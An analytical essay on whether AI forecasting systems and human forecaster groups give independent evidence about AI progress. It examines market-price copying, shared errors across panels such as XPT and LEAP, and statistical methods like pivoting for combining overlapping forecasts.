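AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on questions that resolve within a few months, so they could be a useful check on human forecasts. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) puts experts' and Metaculus's probabilities next to forecasts from three AI companies, Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch. If the AI and human forecasts agree, the AI forecasts add support only to the extent that they weren't based on the human ones.

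### Where AI forecasters compete

AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). The Cup is a seasonal contest of about fifty questions in which bots compete directly with people, though only people can win prizes. In July, Metaculus users had estimated a 15% chance that a bot would win that season, according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten. Luck matters a lot over fifty questions, and the Preseen bot that came third in the spring was 40th partway through the summer.

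Metaculus also runs tournaments for bots and pays ten professional forecasters to answer some of the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a lead far too small to rule out chance. A year earlier, the professionals had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

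In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result on the institute's own benchmark. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives scores of 68.9 for the typical superforecaster and 68.8 for the best AI systems, where 100 is perfect and 50 is the score for always answering 50%. The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems answered different ones later, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty.

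AI systems trade on prediction markets too. One founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a real-money market. If an AI system trades that successfully, its forecasts already affect the price, so the two agree partly because of its own trades.

An AI forecast can depend on other forecasts in three main ways. Developers train models on text that includes people's predictions, many systems can look up current market prices, and rival bots often run on the same few models.

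### Human forecasts in the training data

Most tests of AI forecasters use questions from sites where people have already forecast. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a Manifold question on whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Traders had been betting on it and explaining their reasons since May 2023. A model trained on that page could repeat the market's probability without forecasting, so comparing the two would be circular.

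Paleka and colleagues show that models could copy in this way but don't measure how often it happens. They also point out that two models with similar training cutoffs may have had access to different amounts of human forecasting, so one could look like the better forecaster only because it had more human forecasts to copy.

AI forecasts are probably less independent of human ones on long-run questions about AI than on next month's elections. Toby Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 and Joe Carlsmith's of 5% have been online for years, along with a great deal of commentary on both. A model asked about extinction from AI was almost certainly trained on both. Testing it only on questions written after its training ended would prevent it from copying forecasts on those exact questions, but it could still draw on the general views behind them.

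### Market prices in the prompt

ForecastBench takes half of its questions from Metaculus, Manifold and two similar sites. For those questions, it gives forecasters the site's probability from ten days before the forecasts are due. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, a reply to the parity announcement, notes that forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Two good forecasters would agree fairly closely anyway, but a correlation that high would be hard to reach without using the prices.

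A better way to find out how much a model relies on the price is to withhold it. ForecastBench ran its own baseline models twice on identical questions, with the price and without it. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, an analysis published under a pseudonym, compares the results on the benchmark's 100-point scale:

| Forecast | Score |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50 |
| Baseline models without the price | 51.5 |
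| Baseline models with the price | 68.1 |
| The price itself, unchanged | 70.9 |

Nearly all of these models' accuracy came from the price, and on average their changes to it reduced accuracy. But the baseline models lacked the tools that stronger entries use to research a question. Outside developers' systems have no such paired runs, so the table can't show how much the best AI forecasters depend on prices.

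Their scores give some indication. Of 527 entries on ForecastBench, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and none was clearly better once Dominus adjusted for the number of tests. An AI system called Cassi and the superforecasters' median came closest. Each would pass a significance test without that adjustment, which Dominus argues is unnecessary for these two because other people had singled them out beforehand. That argument is weaker for Cassi, because the Forecasting Research Institute had named it for scoring so well, presumably on many of the same questions, so some of its lead could still be luck.

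The superforecasters had seen the prices too, and one of them wrote that a price of 36% was "about right". When an AI system and a superforecaster agree on one of these questions, they may both just be keeping their forecasts close to the same market price.

Several of the leading AI entries gave forecasts within half a percentage point of the market price on more than 40% of questions, and one did so on 67%. These matches may reflect copying, but they can also occur without it, because about half of the questions had prices within five points of 0% or 100%. When the market price is 1%, a forecaster who has never seen it could easily give 1% as well.

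### A test on interest rates

The Financial Times compared forecasts of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024 from an AI system, the market and superforecasters. According to Good Judgment, the AI system was about as accurate as the market. In its explanation for the April 2026 meeting, the system wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". For the September 2025 meeting, it had listed two of its anchors, the prediction market Polymarket and CME FedWatch, which calculates the chance of a rate change from futures prices.

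An AI system could match the market's accuracy by copying it or by forecasting equally well on its own. The system's explanations favour copying, though a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its number. The system also didn't copy the market exactly. Before the September cut, the market's probability of a cut was in the low 90s, while the system's dipped below 90% before the two converged.

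Good Judgment, which sells its superforecasters' forecasts, says that they stayed at 100% throughout and have consistently beaten the market on Fed decisions. Forecasting 100% rather than 92% on one event that happened is a small success. Harford, a Financial Times columnist, also writes that AI systems do no better or worse than the market on rate decisions, which supports the main result but not Good Judgment's explanation of it.

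### Many bots on a few models

A bot is usually a general model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, plus a program that directs it to do research and produce a forecast. Metaculus surveyed 39 developers after a tournament in autumn 2025, and its *FutureEval Forecasting Bot Maker Survey* concludes that "everyone is using frontier models", meaning the most capable ones available, and that the surrounding program makes much more difference to the results than the model does. Two bots that use the same model can therefore differ in accuracy, but they still share its training data.

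AI forecasting systems may also share an operator or a news source. Metaculus ran 62 of the 173 bots in the spring 2026 tournament, according to its *FutureEval Spring Results*. *AI forecasting in 2026* lists Metaculus entries in recent Cups whose names pair models from Google and Anthropic with the same news search service, AskNews. If that service missed an important article, both companies' models would miss it.

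Developers often average several forecasts from one bot, which Metaculus lists as a best practice. Averaging reduces random variation between runs but does not remove errors that the model makes every time.

Alexander asked FutureSearch's and Preseen's AI systems whether the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040. FutureSearch's system estimated a 7% chance and Preseen's 8.8%, while a human superforecaster estimated 5–10%, depending on how she read the question. The two systems gave chances of 1% and 2.2% for a US–China treaty to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. Alexander, who wants such a treaty, wasn't persuaded by these low estimates because he thought the question was unlike those on which AI forecasters have proved themselves. The systems' agreement doesn't resolve that concern, since two systems built in similar ways could both be wrong on an unfamiliar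 kind of question.

### How far three models shared errors

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tried to measure how far models from different companies make the same mistakes. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 yes-or-no Metaculus questions that had resolved between 2019 and 2025. The models received each question's title and background but no search results or community prediction, and had to reply with only a probability.

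The models' errors had a correlation of 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini, an average of 0.77. By the formula for dependent sources, the three models together are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, though Spiro gives 1.3. He compares the average with the correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 he cites for human forecasters, and concludes that the models are in effect "a single oracle with noise".

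The 0.77 is weaker evidence than it looks. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If two people independently pick a random probability between 0% and 100% for every question, both will be too low when an event happens and too high when it doesn't. Their errors will have a correlation of 0.75 if half of the events happen.

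So the correlation of 0.77 means that averaging the three models would improve their scores only a little, but it can't show that they have the same misconceptions. It can be safely compared with the human figures only if those came from yes-or-no questions and the same calculation. A fairer test would calculate the correlation separately for events that happened and events that didn't. The correlation between the random guessers would then be zero, and any correlation between the models would come from something they had in common, even if only that some questions were harder than others.

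The three models do appear to share a bias toward "yes". On average, Claude overestimates the chance of "yes" by 7 points, GPT-4o by 12 and Gemini by 14. Averaging their forecasts would leave a bias of about 11 points.

The models were also poor forecasters by today's standards. Spiro uses a version of the Brier score in which always saying 50% scores 0.25, half what it scores on the scale that Mellers and colleagues used. Claude scored 0.161 and the other two about 0.18, against 0.084 for the Metaculus community. Some of the models' accuracy may have been memory, because they could have learnt the outcomes in training. When Spiro dropped the 154 questions that all three models had got right with extreme confidence, GPT-4o and Gemini scored 0.242 and 0.248, hardly better than always saying 50%. This test is harsh, because some of those questions may simply have been easy. Either way, the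 study provides little evidence about whether today's much better systems, with search and longer reasoning, make the same mistakes as each other.

### Did the crowd move toward the models?

Spiro also looked for signs that people had started to copy AI. He took 179 Metaculus questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022 and compared the community prediction just before that month with the first one after 1 February 2023. Community predictions tended to move toward the forecasts that the three models later gave, with a correlation of 0.20.

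But the crowd had also moved toward the eventual outcomes, as crowds do when news arrives, and the models' forecasts leaned the same way. After Spiro adjusted for this, the crowd had moved only 2.3% of the way toward the models' forecasts, which could easily be chance. The study had a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size, and its results are compatible with anything from a slight movement away from the models' forecasts to a movement 7% of the way toward them.

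The timing weakens the test further. None of the three models existed in February 2023, so nobody could have copied their forecasts. ChatGPT had been out for about two months, and few people would have had reason to trust it for forecasting. The result is therefore almost no evidence about forecasters in late 2026, who can consult systems that forecast as well as professionals.

Spiro's last analysis tested whether people and models forecast too high or too low on the same subjects. Across five subjects, the correlation between the crowd's average errors and the models' was 0.87 for questions resolved before ChatGPT's release and −0.28 for those resolved after. He suggests that the models had learnt people's biases from their training data, and that Metaculus users may later have corrected for AI's overconfidence.

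Each correlation is based on five points, and the change between them isn't statistically significant. The change comes almost entirely from technology, which had 16 questions in the earlier period and eight in the later one. Without technology, the correlation goes from 0.55 to 0.41. These figures are too unreliable to show that people's biases passed into the models, though that may well have happened, since the models learnt from what people wrote.

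### Agreeing with a number it has read

An AI system's forecast can stay close to a crowd's and hide disagreement. Suppose a crowd forecasts 30%, and everything else the system finds points to 50%. If the system gives the crowd's forecast 80% of the weight, it will publish 34%. A reader would probably take this as support for the crowd, even though the system's own research pointed to a much higher probability.

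The organisers of a human panel can't make people forget a number they have seen, but developers can rerun a system from the start with forecasting sites blocked. Publishing both forecasts would show what the system's own research added. The block wouldn't be perfect, because news articles quote market prices and the training data would stay the same. ForecastBench's baseline models also show that a forecast made without the market price may be so inaccurate that its agreement with other forecasts is weak evidence.

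When only one forecast is available, the system's record against the crowd is more useful for judging independence than its overall accuracy. Paleka and colleagues propose showing AI systems the crowd's forecast and scoring them on how much they improve on it. A system that copied the forecast would score zero, however accurate the crowd was. A system with a good score might still depend on another crowd, since it could beat Manifold's price by reading Polymarket's.

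An accurate AI forecast can corroborate a crowd forecast that the system has already read only if the system would probably have given a different number had the crowd been wrong. The same is true of a person who looks at the community prediction first. For questions about next month's interest rates, a few dozen outcomes could begin to show how often a system catches the crowd's mistakes. No such record exists for human extinction by 2100, and the models' training data almost certainly included the best-known estimates, so an AI forecast of 5% should barely change anyone's mind.

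## Do the sources' forecasts and errors move together?

In the nine months to spring 2026, LEAP's experts and superforecasters both raised their expectations of AI's impact, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*. Their forecasts moved together, but that doesn't show whether they shared errors. Testing whether two sources share errors requires asking both the same questions, waiting for the outcomes, and comparing the size and direction of each source's errors.

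Very few AI questions have been forecast by more than one source and then resolved. Most available results suggest that forecasters underestimated AI's progress on tests and its revenue, though some communities made much larger errors than others.

### Measuring shared errors

Both sources should forecast at about the same time, since one that answers six months later has more information. They should also use the same resolution rules. An analyst can then subtract the outcome from each source's forecast on each question and check whether the two sources tend to be too high, or too low, on the same questions.

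The usual correlation coefficient leaves out any bias that two sources share, which can be their most important shared error. Suppose two sources forecast AI's scores on four benchmarks. The first is too low by 20, 10, 30 and 20 points, and the second by 25, 15, 15 and 25. Both are 20 points too low on average, but the correlation is exactly zero because the coefficient measures each error from its source's average error. Averaging the two forecasts gives a root-mean-square error of 20.5 points, hardly better than the 20.6 of the second source alone. If the errors are measured from zero instead, the correlation is 0.91, which much better reflects how little the extra source helps.

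On yes-or-no questions, even random guessers' errors are correlated unless you separate the events that happened from those that didn't. This problem affected Spiro's study of three AI models.

Shared errors don't have to come from overlap, either. If a company makes a breakthrough that nobody could have foreseen, two forecasters with no sources in common will both be too low. Averaging their forecasts won't correct a shared error, whatever its cause. But the cause affects how they do on the next question, because forecasters will probably repeat an error that comes from a habit they both picked up from the same blogs, and may not repeat one caused by an unforeseeable event.

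The test also needs a lot of questions. If two sources' errors had a correlation of 0.5 over 38 questions, the true correlation could plausibly be between 0.2 and 0.7, making the pair equivalent to between 1.2 and 1.7 independent sources. The range is wider still if the questions are related, as AI questions usually are, because faster progress raises almost every score at once.

### Two platforms, the same questions

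In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress that ran on both Metaculus and Hypermind, another crowd forecasting platform, which makes them a nearly ideal test of whether the two crowds' errors move together. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed only the Metaculus forecasts, on the 69 questions that had resolved. They were too low on benchmarks and too high on computing power and the number of new papers, but these errors cancelled out and Prieto found no overall bias. The Hypermind forecasts could show whether a second crowd made the same pattern of mistakes.

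Prieto also found that Metaculus was no more accurate on questions with more forecasters, over a range of 25 to 100 people. If forecasters' errors were unrelated, going from 25 people to 100 should halve the typical error. But if the errors had a correlation of only 0.1, 25 forecasters would be equivalent to 7.4 independent ones, and 100 would be equivalent to 9.2. The typical error would then fall by about a tenth, which would be hard to detect in 69 questions.

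*AI forecasting two years in*, a smaller comparison that does include both platforms, scores forecasts of AI's mid-2023 results on MATH (contest problems) and MMLU (multiple-choice exams up to postgraduate level). The year before, the forecasters, the post's author and the experts the author spoke to had all been far too low. This time Hypermind's MATH forecast was good, and somewhat better than Metaculus's, but its MMLU forecast was again much too low.

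That second miss was partly foreseeable. *AI forecasting two years in* reports its author's earlier warning that Hypermind's median of 72.5% looked too low, because combining two existing models would already give 74.2%. Metaculus did better overall, so the two crowds didn't make identical mistakes. But two questions are too few for a useful correlation, because a coefficient calculated from two points is almost always 1 or −1.

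### XPT's first 38 answers

Experts and superforecasters answered the same questions in XPT, and 38 of the 172 had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters were almost exactly as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A sample of the educated public was 1.82 standard deviations less accurate than the median participant.

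Equal accuracy is compatible with any amount of shared error. Two students can both score 70% on an exam by getting the same questions wrong or by getting different ones wrong. The direction of the misses is more informative, and on AI both groups were too low. They gave these probabilities to results that AI systems went on to achieve:

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
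| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

These four failures may be closer to a single failure. If the four results were unrelated, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' would imply 1 in 500. The outcomes would then favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But if the general pace of AI decided everything, so that a gold medal could only come along with the other three results, the chances would be 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts, and the outcomes would favour the experts by less than 4 to 1. The truth is probably somewhere in between.

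Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines removed only 0.01 million.

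On all six of these results, the two groups erred in the same direction, so the average of their forecasts would have been less accurate than the better group's forecast. But the six make the problem look worse than it is, because the institute singled them out as surprises. Many of the other questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or slow-moving quantities that stayed on trend, and both groups may have been nearly right about those.

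In all six cases, the experts expected faster technological progress than the superforecasters did, which made the experts' errors smaller on AI and larger on climate.

The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, because individual errors partly cancelled out. But it was no more accurate than extending the current trend. This suggests a way to separate errors caused by shared judgement from errors caused by events that surprised both groups. An analyst could subtract the trend line's error on each question from each group's error and check whether the remaining errors are still correlated. If they are, the two groups were departing from the trend in the same wrong direction.

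### A proof that hasn't counted yet

LEAP's experts and superforecasters both gave AI about a 20% chance of solving, or helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, with the company's model Claude. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) gives the proof's length as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Two organisations that work on Lean and its library of mathematics confirmed the proof on 21 November.

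This doesn't yet settle LEAP's question. As Dan Mayland explained in his interview with the Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP treats a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for each one, says it is. Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems*, it won't even consider a solution until three things have happened:

- a qualifying outlet has published it
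- at least two years have passed since then
- mathematicians around the world have generally accepted it

If AI only assisted, five specialists must also agree that its part was original, important and probably impossible without AI.

To count by the end of 2030, a solution has to appear in a qualifying outlet by the end of 2028. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge released his proof as code, without a paper explaining it in ordinary language, so the two years have probably not started. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute expects the path to human understanding to be "arduous" and defends the slow pace of its evaluations. By Mayland's count, the only earlier award, for the Poincaré conjecture, came seven years after publication. LEAP's question could easily resolve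 as no, even though AI proved the Riemann hypothesis four years before the deadline.

If the question resolves as yes, that won't refute the 20% forecasts, because events with a 20% chance happen about one time in five. You would need many such forecasts to see whether far more than a fifth came true. A single outcome can still be evidence for one forecaster over another. Mayland said 40%, so a yes would double the odds that his view was better than the median one, and a no would cut them by a quarter.

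The near-identical medians were weak corroboration because the question has two parts, and people can reach 20% in very different ways. Suppose the typical expert thought AI had a 25% chance of solving a problem in time and the Clay Institute then had an 80% chance of accepting the solution by the deadline, while the typical superforecaster put these chances at 60% and 33%. Both would answer about 20%. After the Riemann proof, the expert should say 80% and the superforecaster 33%. Their earlier agreement would have been a coincidence that hid disagreement about both AI and mathematicians. LEAP could check for this by asking the same people about each part separately.

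Before the proof, forecasts from other sources were close to LEAP's. On Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), 18 forecasters gave a 26.8% chance that it would happen before 2030. A small Manifold market, *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem*, stood at 31% for 2025 to 2029. The four numbers are all roughly one in four, but they don't necessarily show a consensus, because the questions differ. The Metaculus question requires the AI to work on its own and a journal to publish the result, with no two-year wait, so someone who agreed completely with LEAP's median forecaster about AI could have given a quite different answer there.

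AI researchers had expected a much longer wait. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, whose median date for AI solving an unsolved problem of this kind was about 2054. That question was about solving the problem, so slow prize rules don't explain the 28-year miss. Todd also calls his own estimate of a 7% chance by December 2027 "woefully off". It was far too low as a forecast of AI's ability, but the Clay Institute's rules make it almost impossible for the question to resolve yes by then, so 7% would score very well under LEAP's rules.

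### Why LEAP's professions agree

Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the forecasts of LEAP's computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, and few of these differences were statistically significant. One explanation is that people with different training looked at the evidence and reached similar conclusions. That would be encouraging, because an economist who studies how slowly firms adopt new tools shouldn't make quite the same mistakes as an engineer who builds models. A less encouraging explanation is that they had all read the same baselines and news, so the four groups' forecasts were not independent.

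With samples this size, the groups may agree less than they appear to. If each of the four groups had about 85 members, the averages of any two would need to differ by 0.3 standard deviations of individual opinion for the difference to be statistically significant. Experts disagreed so widely within each group that a difference of that size could be many percentage points. The groups' medians could also match simply because each profession has a similar mix of enthusiasts and doubters.

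Outcomes so far give some support to the discouraging explanation. The experts' median forecast was that AI would score 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and the public's was 50%. Todd, who is on the panel, reports that AI reached 94% in September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he forecast 23% for the end of 2026, well above the average for experts, superforecasters or the public, and AI passed 50% a year before that date. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

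Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, and he says most forecasters were right not to expect large effects on GDP or employment yet. But where LEAP's members underestimated AI, asking a different profession did not give a more accurate forecast.

LEAP's outdated 2% baseline for AI-assisted work probably caused another shared error. According to Todd, most forecasters expected 4% by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. The typical forecast was double the baseline forecasters were shown, but it implied no growth from the revised figure of 4.1%. Without the old baseline, many people would probably have given higher forecasts, and some would have overshot, since doubling 4.1% gives 8.2%.

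### Communities that missed differently

A less representative group did much better than other forecasters on some of the same measures, which makes it less reasonable to blame the others' underestimates of AI on events that nobody could have predicted. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses this group, 421 people surveyed by the AI Digest, which recruited them mostly through its newsletter and posts on X. Half of them expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that this would turn out extremely badly.

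The AI Digest survey's median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and AI scored 40.7%. On LEAP, in August 2025 or later, Todd forecast 32% for the end of 2026, and he was more optimistic than most of the panel. So most LEAP members expected a lower score than the AI Digest respondents did, even though they answered later and their forecasts were for a date a year later. The two surveys may have given people different starting points, since OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score from 2% to 24% around the time of the AI Digest survey, but LEAP's error was still avoidable.

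Some forecasters have instead overestimated AI progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress published in 2025, included measurable predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculate that AI advanced at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, and later data raised that estimate to about 75%. But even they underestimated revenue. Todd notes that the scenario put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

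| Forecasts | Too slow on | About right on | Too fast on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus tournament | Benchmarks | Economic indicators | Computing power, number of papers |
| XPT | Benchmarks, Olympiad gold | | |
| AI Digest survey | Cybersecurity and computer-use tests, revenue | FrontierMath, a test of machine learning research | A coding test, public concern about AI |
| LEAP | Mathematics and coding tests, revenue | GDP and jobs | |
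| *AI 2027* | Revenue | | Overall pace |

The questions and dates in this table differ too much to calculate a correlation, but the table helps show where another source might be useful. LEAP predicted slower progress than occurred and *AI 2027* predicted faster, so a number between the two would probably have been more accurate than either. Every group in the table that forecast revenue underestimated it, so any average of their forecasts would also have been too low.

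The AI Digest survey also gave respondents an outdated starting revenue of $4.7 billion, while Epoch AI estimates that the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion for 2025 implied that revenue would grow 3.4 times. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, but actual revenue was $30.4 billion. The outdated figure therefore explains at most part of the miss, and the rest came from revenue growing faster than these unusually optimistic respondents expected.

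Experts don't always underestimate AI. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the predictions 352 AI scientists had made for 32 milestones about six years earlier, and judged them "just right" overall. Anyone who corrects every forecast upward because recent ones were too low is assuming that the shared error will continue.

### Samotsvety and Metaculus

In 2022 Samotsvety, a small group of forecasters with strong records, put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 25%, while Metaculus's estimate was 2–2.5%, although the two groups overlapped. Eli Lifland, a Samotsvety member who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, was tenth on a Metaculus leaderboard that rewards forecasting on many questions.

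Even before the outcome is known, the difference between two forecasts of the same event equals the difference between their errors. If the two groups were answering the same question, their errors differed by about 23 percentage points. The questions weren't identical, but their wording would have to differ enormously to explain a tenfold gap. At least in this case, people from overlapping communities weren't all repeating one estimate.

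Lifland gave two reasons for putting little weight on Metaculus's AI forecasts. Its scoring encouraged people to make quick forecasts on many questions, and he guessed that fewer than a fifth of its AI forecasters had done work equivalent to reading Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI. The site also combined forecasts from anyone with an account, whereas Samotsvety had chosen its members for their accuracy.

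The second reason is weaker than it sounds. Metaculus also calculated a forecast that gave more weight to users with better records, but as Lifland himself pointed out, it was hardly more accurate than the ordinary community prediction. On yes-or-no questions, its log score at resolution was 0.438, compared with 0.426 for the community prediction (higher is better). Lifland took this as a reason to distrust the weighted forecast too, but it also suggests that picking out the best Metaculus users didn't improve accuracy much, at least on the site's questions as a whole.

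Another forecaster defended Samotsvety by citing Lifland's record. Lifland alone had been about as accurate as the whole Metaculus crowd, slightly worse when questions resolved and better over their full lifetime, so the forecaster argued that several people like him together should beat it comfortably. The lifetime comparison is a little unfair to the crowd, which has few members when a question first opens. People also joked that Metaculus users could safely give low probabilities of the world ending, since nobody would be around to deduct their points if it did.

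Lifland's record comes from questions that have resolved, and it may not carry over to forecasts of catastrophe. In XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 near-term questions and their estimates of long-run risk. The most accurate quarter of participants didn't consistently side with either the worried or the unworried. A better forecasting record is a good reason to prefer Samotsvety's number on next year's benchmarks, but a much weaker reason to choose between 25% and 2% as the risk of catastrophe.

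## How should overlapping forecasts be combined?

Most people combine forecasts by averaging them. If the forecasters share some evidence, a plain average gives that evidence too much weight, and giving some forecasters more weight than others doesn't fix this.

Suppose ten forecasters estimate when AI will reach some milestone. All have read the same report, which points to 2050. Each also has a private piece of evidence, such as experience of using AI in a particular job, and these point to dates between 2026 and 2044, with an average of 2035. The report and each private piece are equally precise, so each forecaster answers halfway between the report's date and their own. The answers range from 2038 to 2047, and their average is 2042.5.

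Someone who could see all eleven equally good pieces of evidence would average them and get about 2036. The plain average of the forecasts is six years later because the report makes up half of every forecast, and therefore half of the average, when its weight should be only an eleventh. Recruiting more forecasters of the same kind would slightly widen the gap. With a hundred forecasters, the best estimate would be about 2035, but the average would still be 2042.5.

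Changing the forecasters' weights can't reduce the report's share, since the report makes up half of each forecast. The best estimate is also earlier than any of the ten answers, so neither a weighted average nor the median could reach it. Satopää (2017), in *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*, proved more generally that if forecasters use their information accurately, a method that always gives a result strictly between the lowest and highest forecasts can't, in practice, use everything they know.

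### Asking what the others will say

Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, propose asking each person for their own best estimate and their guess at the average of everyone else's. The guesses help reveal what information the forecasters share.

In the example, each forecaster knows that the others have read the report but hasn't seen their private evidence. The forecaster's best estimate is that this evidence points, on average, to the date the forecaster thinks most likely. Someone who answers 2042 therefore guesses that the others will answer 2046 on average, halfway between 2042 and the report's 2050. The ten forecasters' guesses average 2046.25.

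An analyst who knows that everyone goes halfway can work out the report's date and the average of the private evidence without seeing either. The average guess is 3.75 years later than the average forecast of 2042.5. That is half the distance to the report's date, which must therefore be 2050. The average forecast is in turn halfway between 2050 and the private evidence, so the private evidence must average 2035. Giving the report one eleventh of the weight and the private evidence the rest produces the right answer, about 2036.

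In practice, nobody knows exactly how much weight forecasters gave to what they share, so Palley and Soll suggest a cautious version, the minimal pivot, which moves the average away from the guesses by the gap between them. Here that gives 2038.75. Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, moves it twice as far, to 2035. He proves that, if the crowd is large and fits the model, doubling is the largest correction of this type whose expected squared error never exceeds that of the plain average, whatever the mix of shared and private evidence.

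Rilling tested both versions on twelve sets of data. The doubled pivot beat the plain average in all of them, and in ten the difference was significant at a lenient 10% level. It cut the typical error by 30% in one coin-flipping experiment, by 12% for grocery prices and by 9% for the calories in pictured food, but by only 3% for the later rounds of a basketball tournament and by less than 1% for an early round. The coin experiments were built to have the mix of shared and private evidence that the model assumes. The basketball games were the only questions about future events.

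### Overlap that forecasters don't know about

The method assumes that everyone starts from the same beliefs and weighs the evidence correctly. It allows for some people having only the shared evidence, but it assumes that those who also have private evidence are equally well informed, that their private evidence is independent of each other's, and that everyone knows what proportion of the crowd has private evidence. Rilling acknowledges that real people don't know this proportion and can't perfectly separate their shared and private information.

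For AI forecasts, the separation matters most. Suppose the ten forecasters' private evidence all came from the same blog, which points to 2035. There are then only two pieces of evidence, and the best estimate is 2042.5, the same as the plain average. If the forecasters know they have all read the blog, they will guess that the others' average is 2042.5, and the method will correctly leave the average unchanged. But if each thinks nobody else has read it, they will guess 2046.25, and the doubled pivot will move the estimate to 2035. The method corrects for overlap that forecasters know about, but can worsen the effects of hidden overlap.

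Forecasters' mistaken beliefs about their peers cause errors too. Suppose that, after reading many bold statements by AI companies, the forecasters guess that their peers will say 2038.5. The doubled pivot would then move their average from 2042.5 to 2050.5, eight years later, because they misjudged their peers rather than AI.

The second number is also useless if forecasters can look it up. On a Metaculus question with a visible community prediction, everyone could enter that prediction as their guess, and the gap would disappear even if the forecasters shared a lot of evidence.

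Pivoting is even harder to use with small probabilities. In Palley and Soll's coin experiment, minimal pivoting tended to be less effective when a coin's true chance of heads was close to 0% or 100%. If experts put the risk of extinction at 3% on average and guess that their peers will say 5%, the doubled pivot gives −1%. An analyst could replace this with zero, but few people would accept zero as the experts' combined view.

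The large panels already ask some questions about how other participants will answer. If XPT's organisers recorded these predictions before participants saw each other's numbers, they could try pivoting on the first private forecasts. LEAP's 23% for rapid progress is less suitable because it is a guess about other panelists, and there is no matching set of panelists' own probabilities.

### Answers more popular than expected

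A related method, from Drazen Prelec and colleagues, suits questions with a few possible answers. It chooses the answer that gets more votes than people predicted, even if another answer gets more votes overall. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (McCoy and Prelec, 2017) explains how a majority can be wrong when superficial evidence is common and better evidence is rare.

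In their example, 80% of people would come across evidence for a claim if it were true, and 70% would do so even if it were false. The claim is false, so 70% of people vote for it and the majority is wrong. But the voters know both rates and are unsure which applies, so on average they predict that about 75% will vote for the claim. Because "false" gets 30% of the vote instead of the predicted 25%, the method correctly chooses it.

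McCoy and Prelec turned this rule into a statistical model that gives a probability for each answer. It performed well against other models in seven studies on subjects ranging from art prices to skin lesions. Like pivoting, it relies on people treating their own view as a clue to other people's, and psychologists have found that they do. In one study, students who were willing to walk around campus wearing a sign that read "Repent" predicted that 61% of others would agree, while those who refused predicted 30%.

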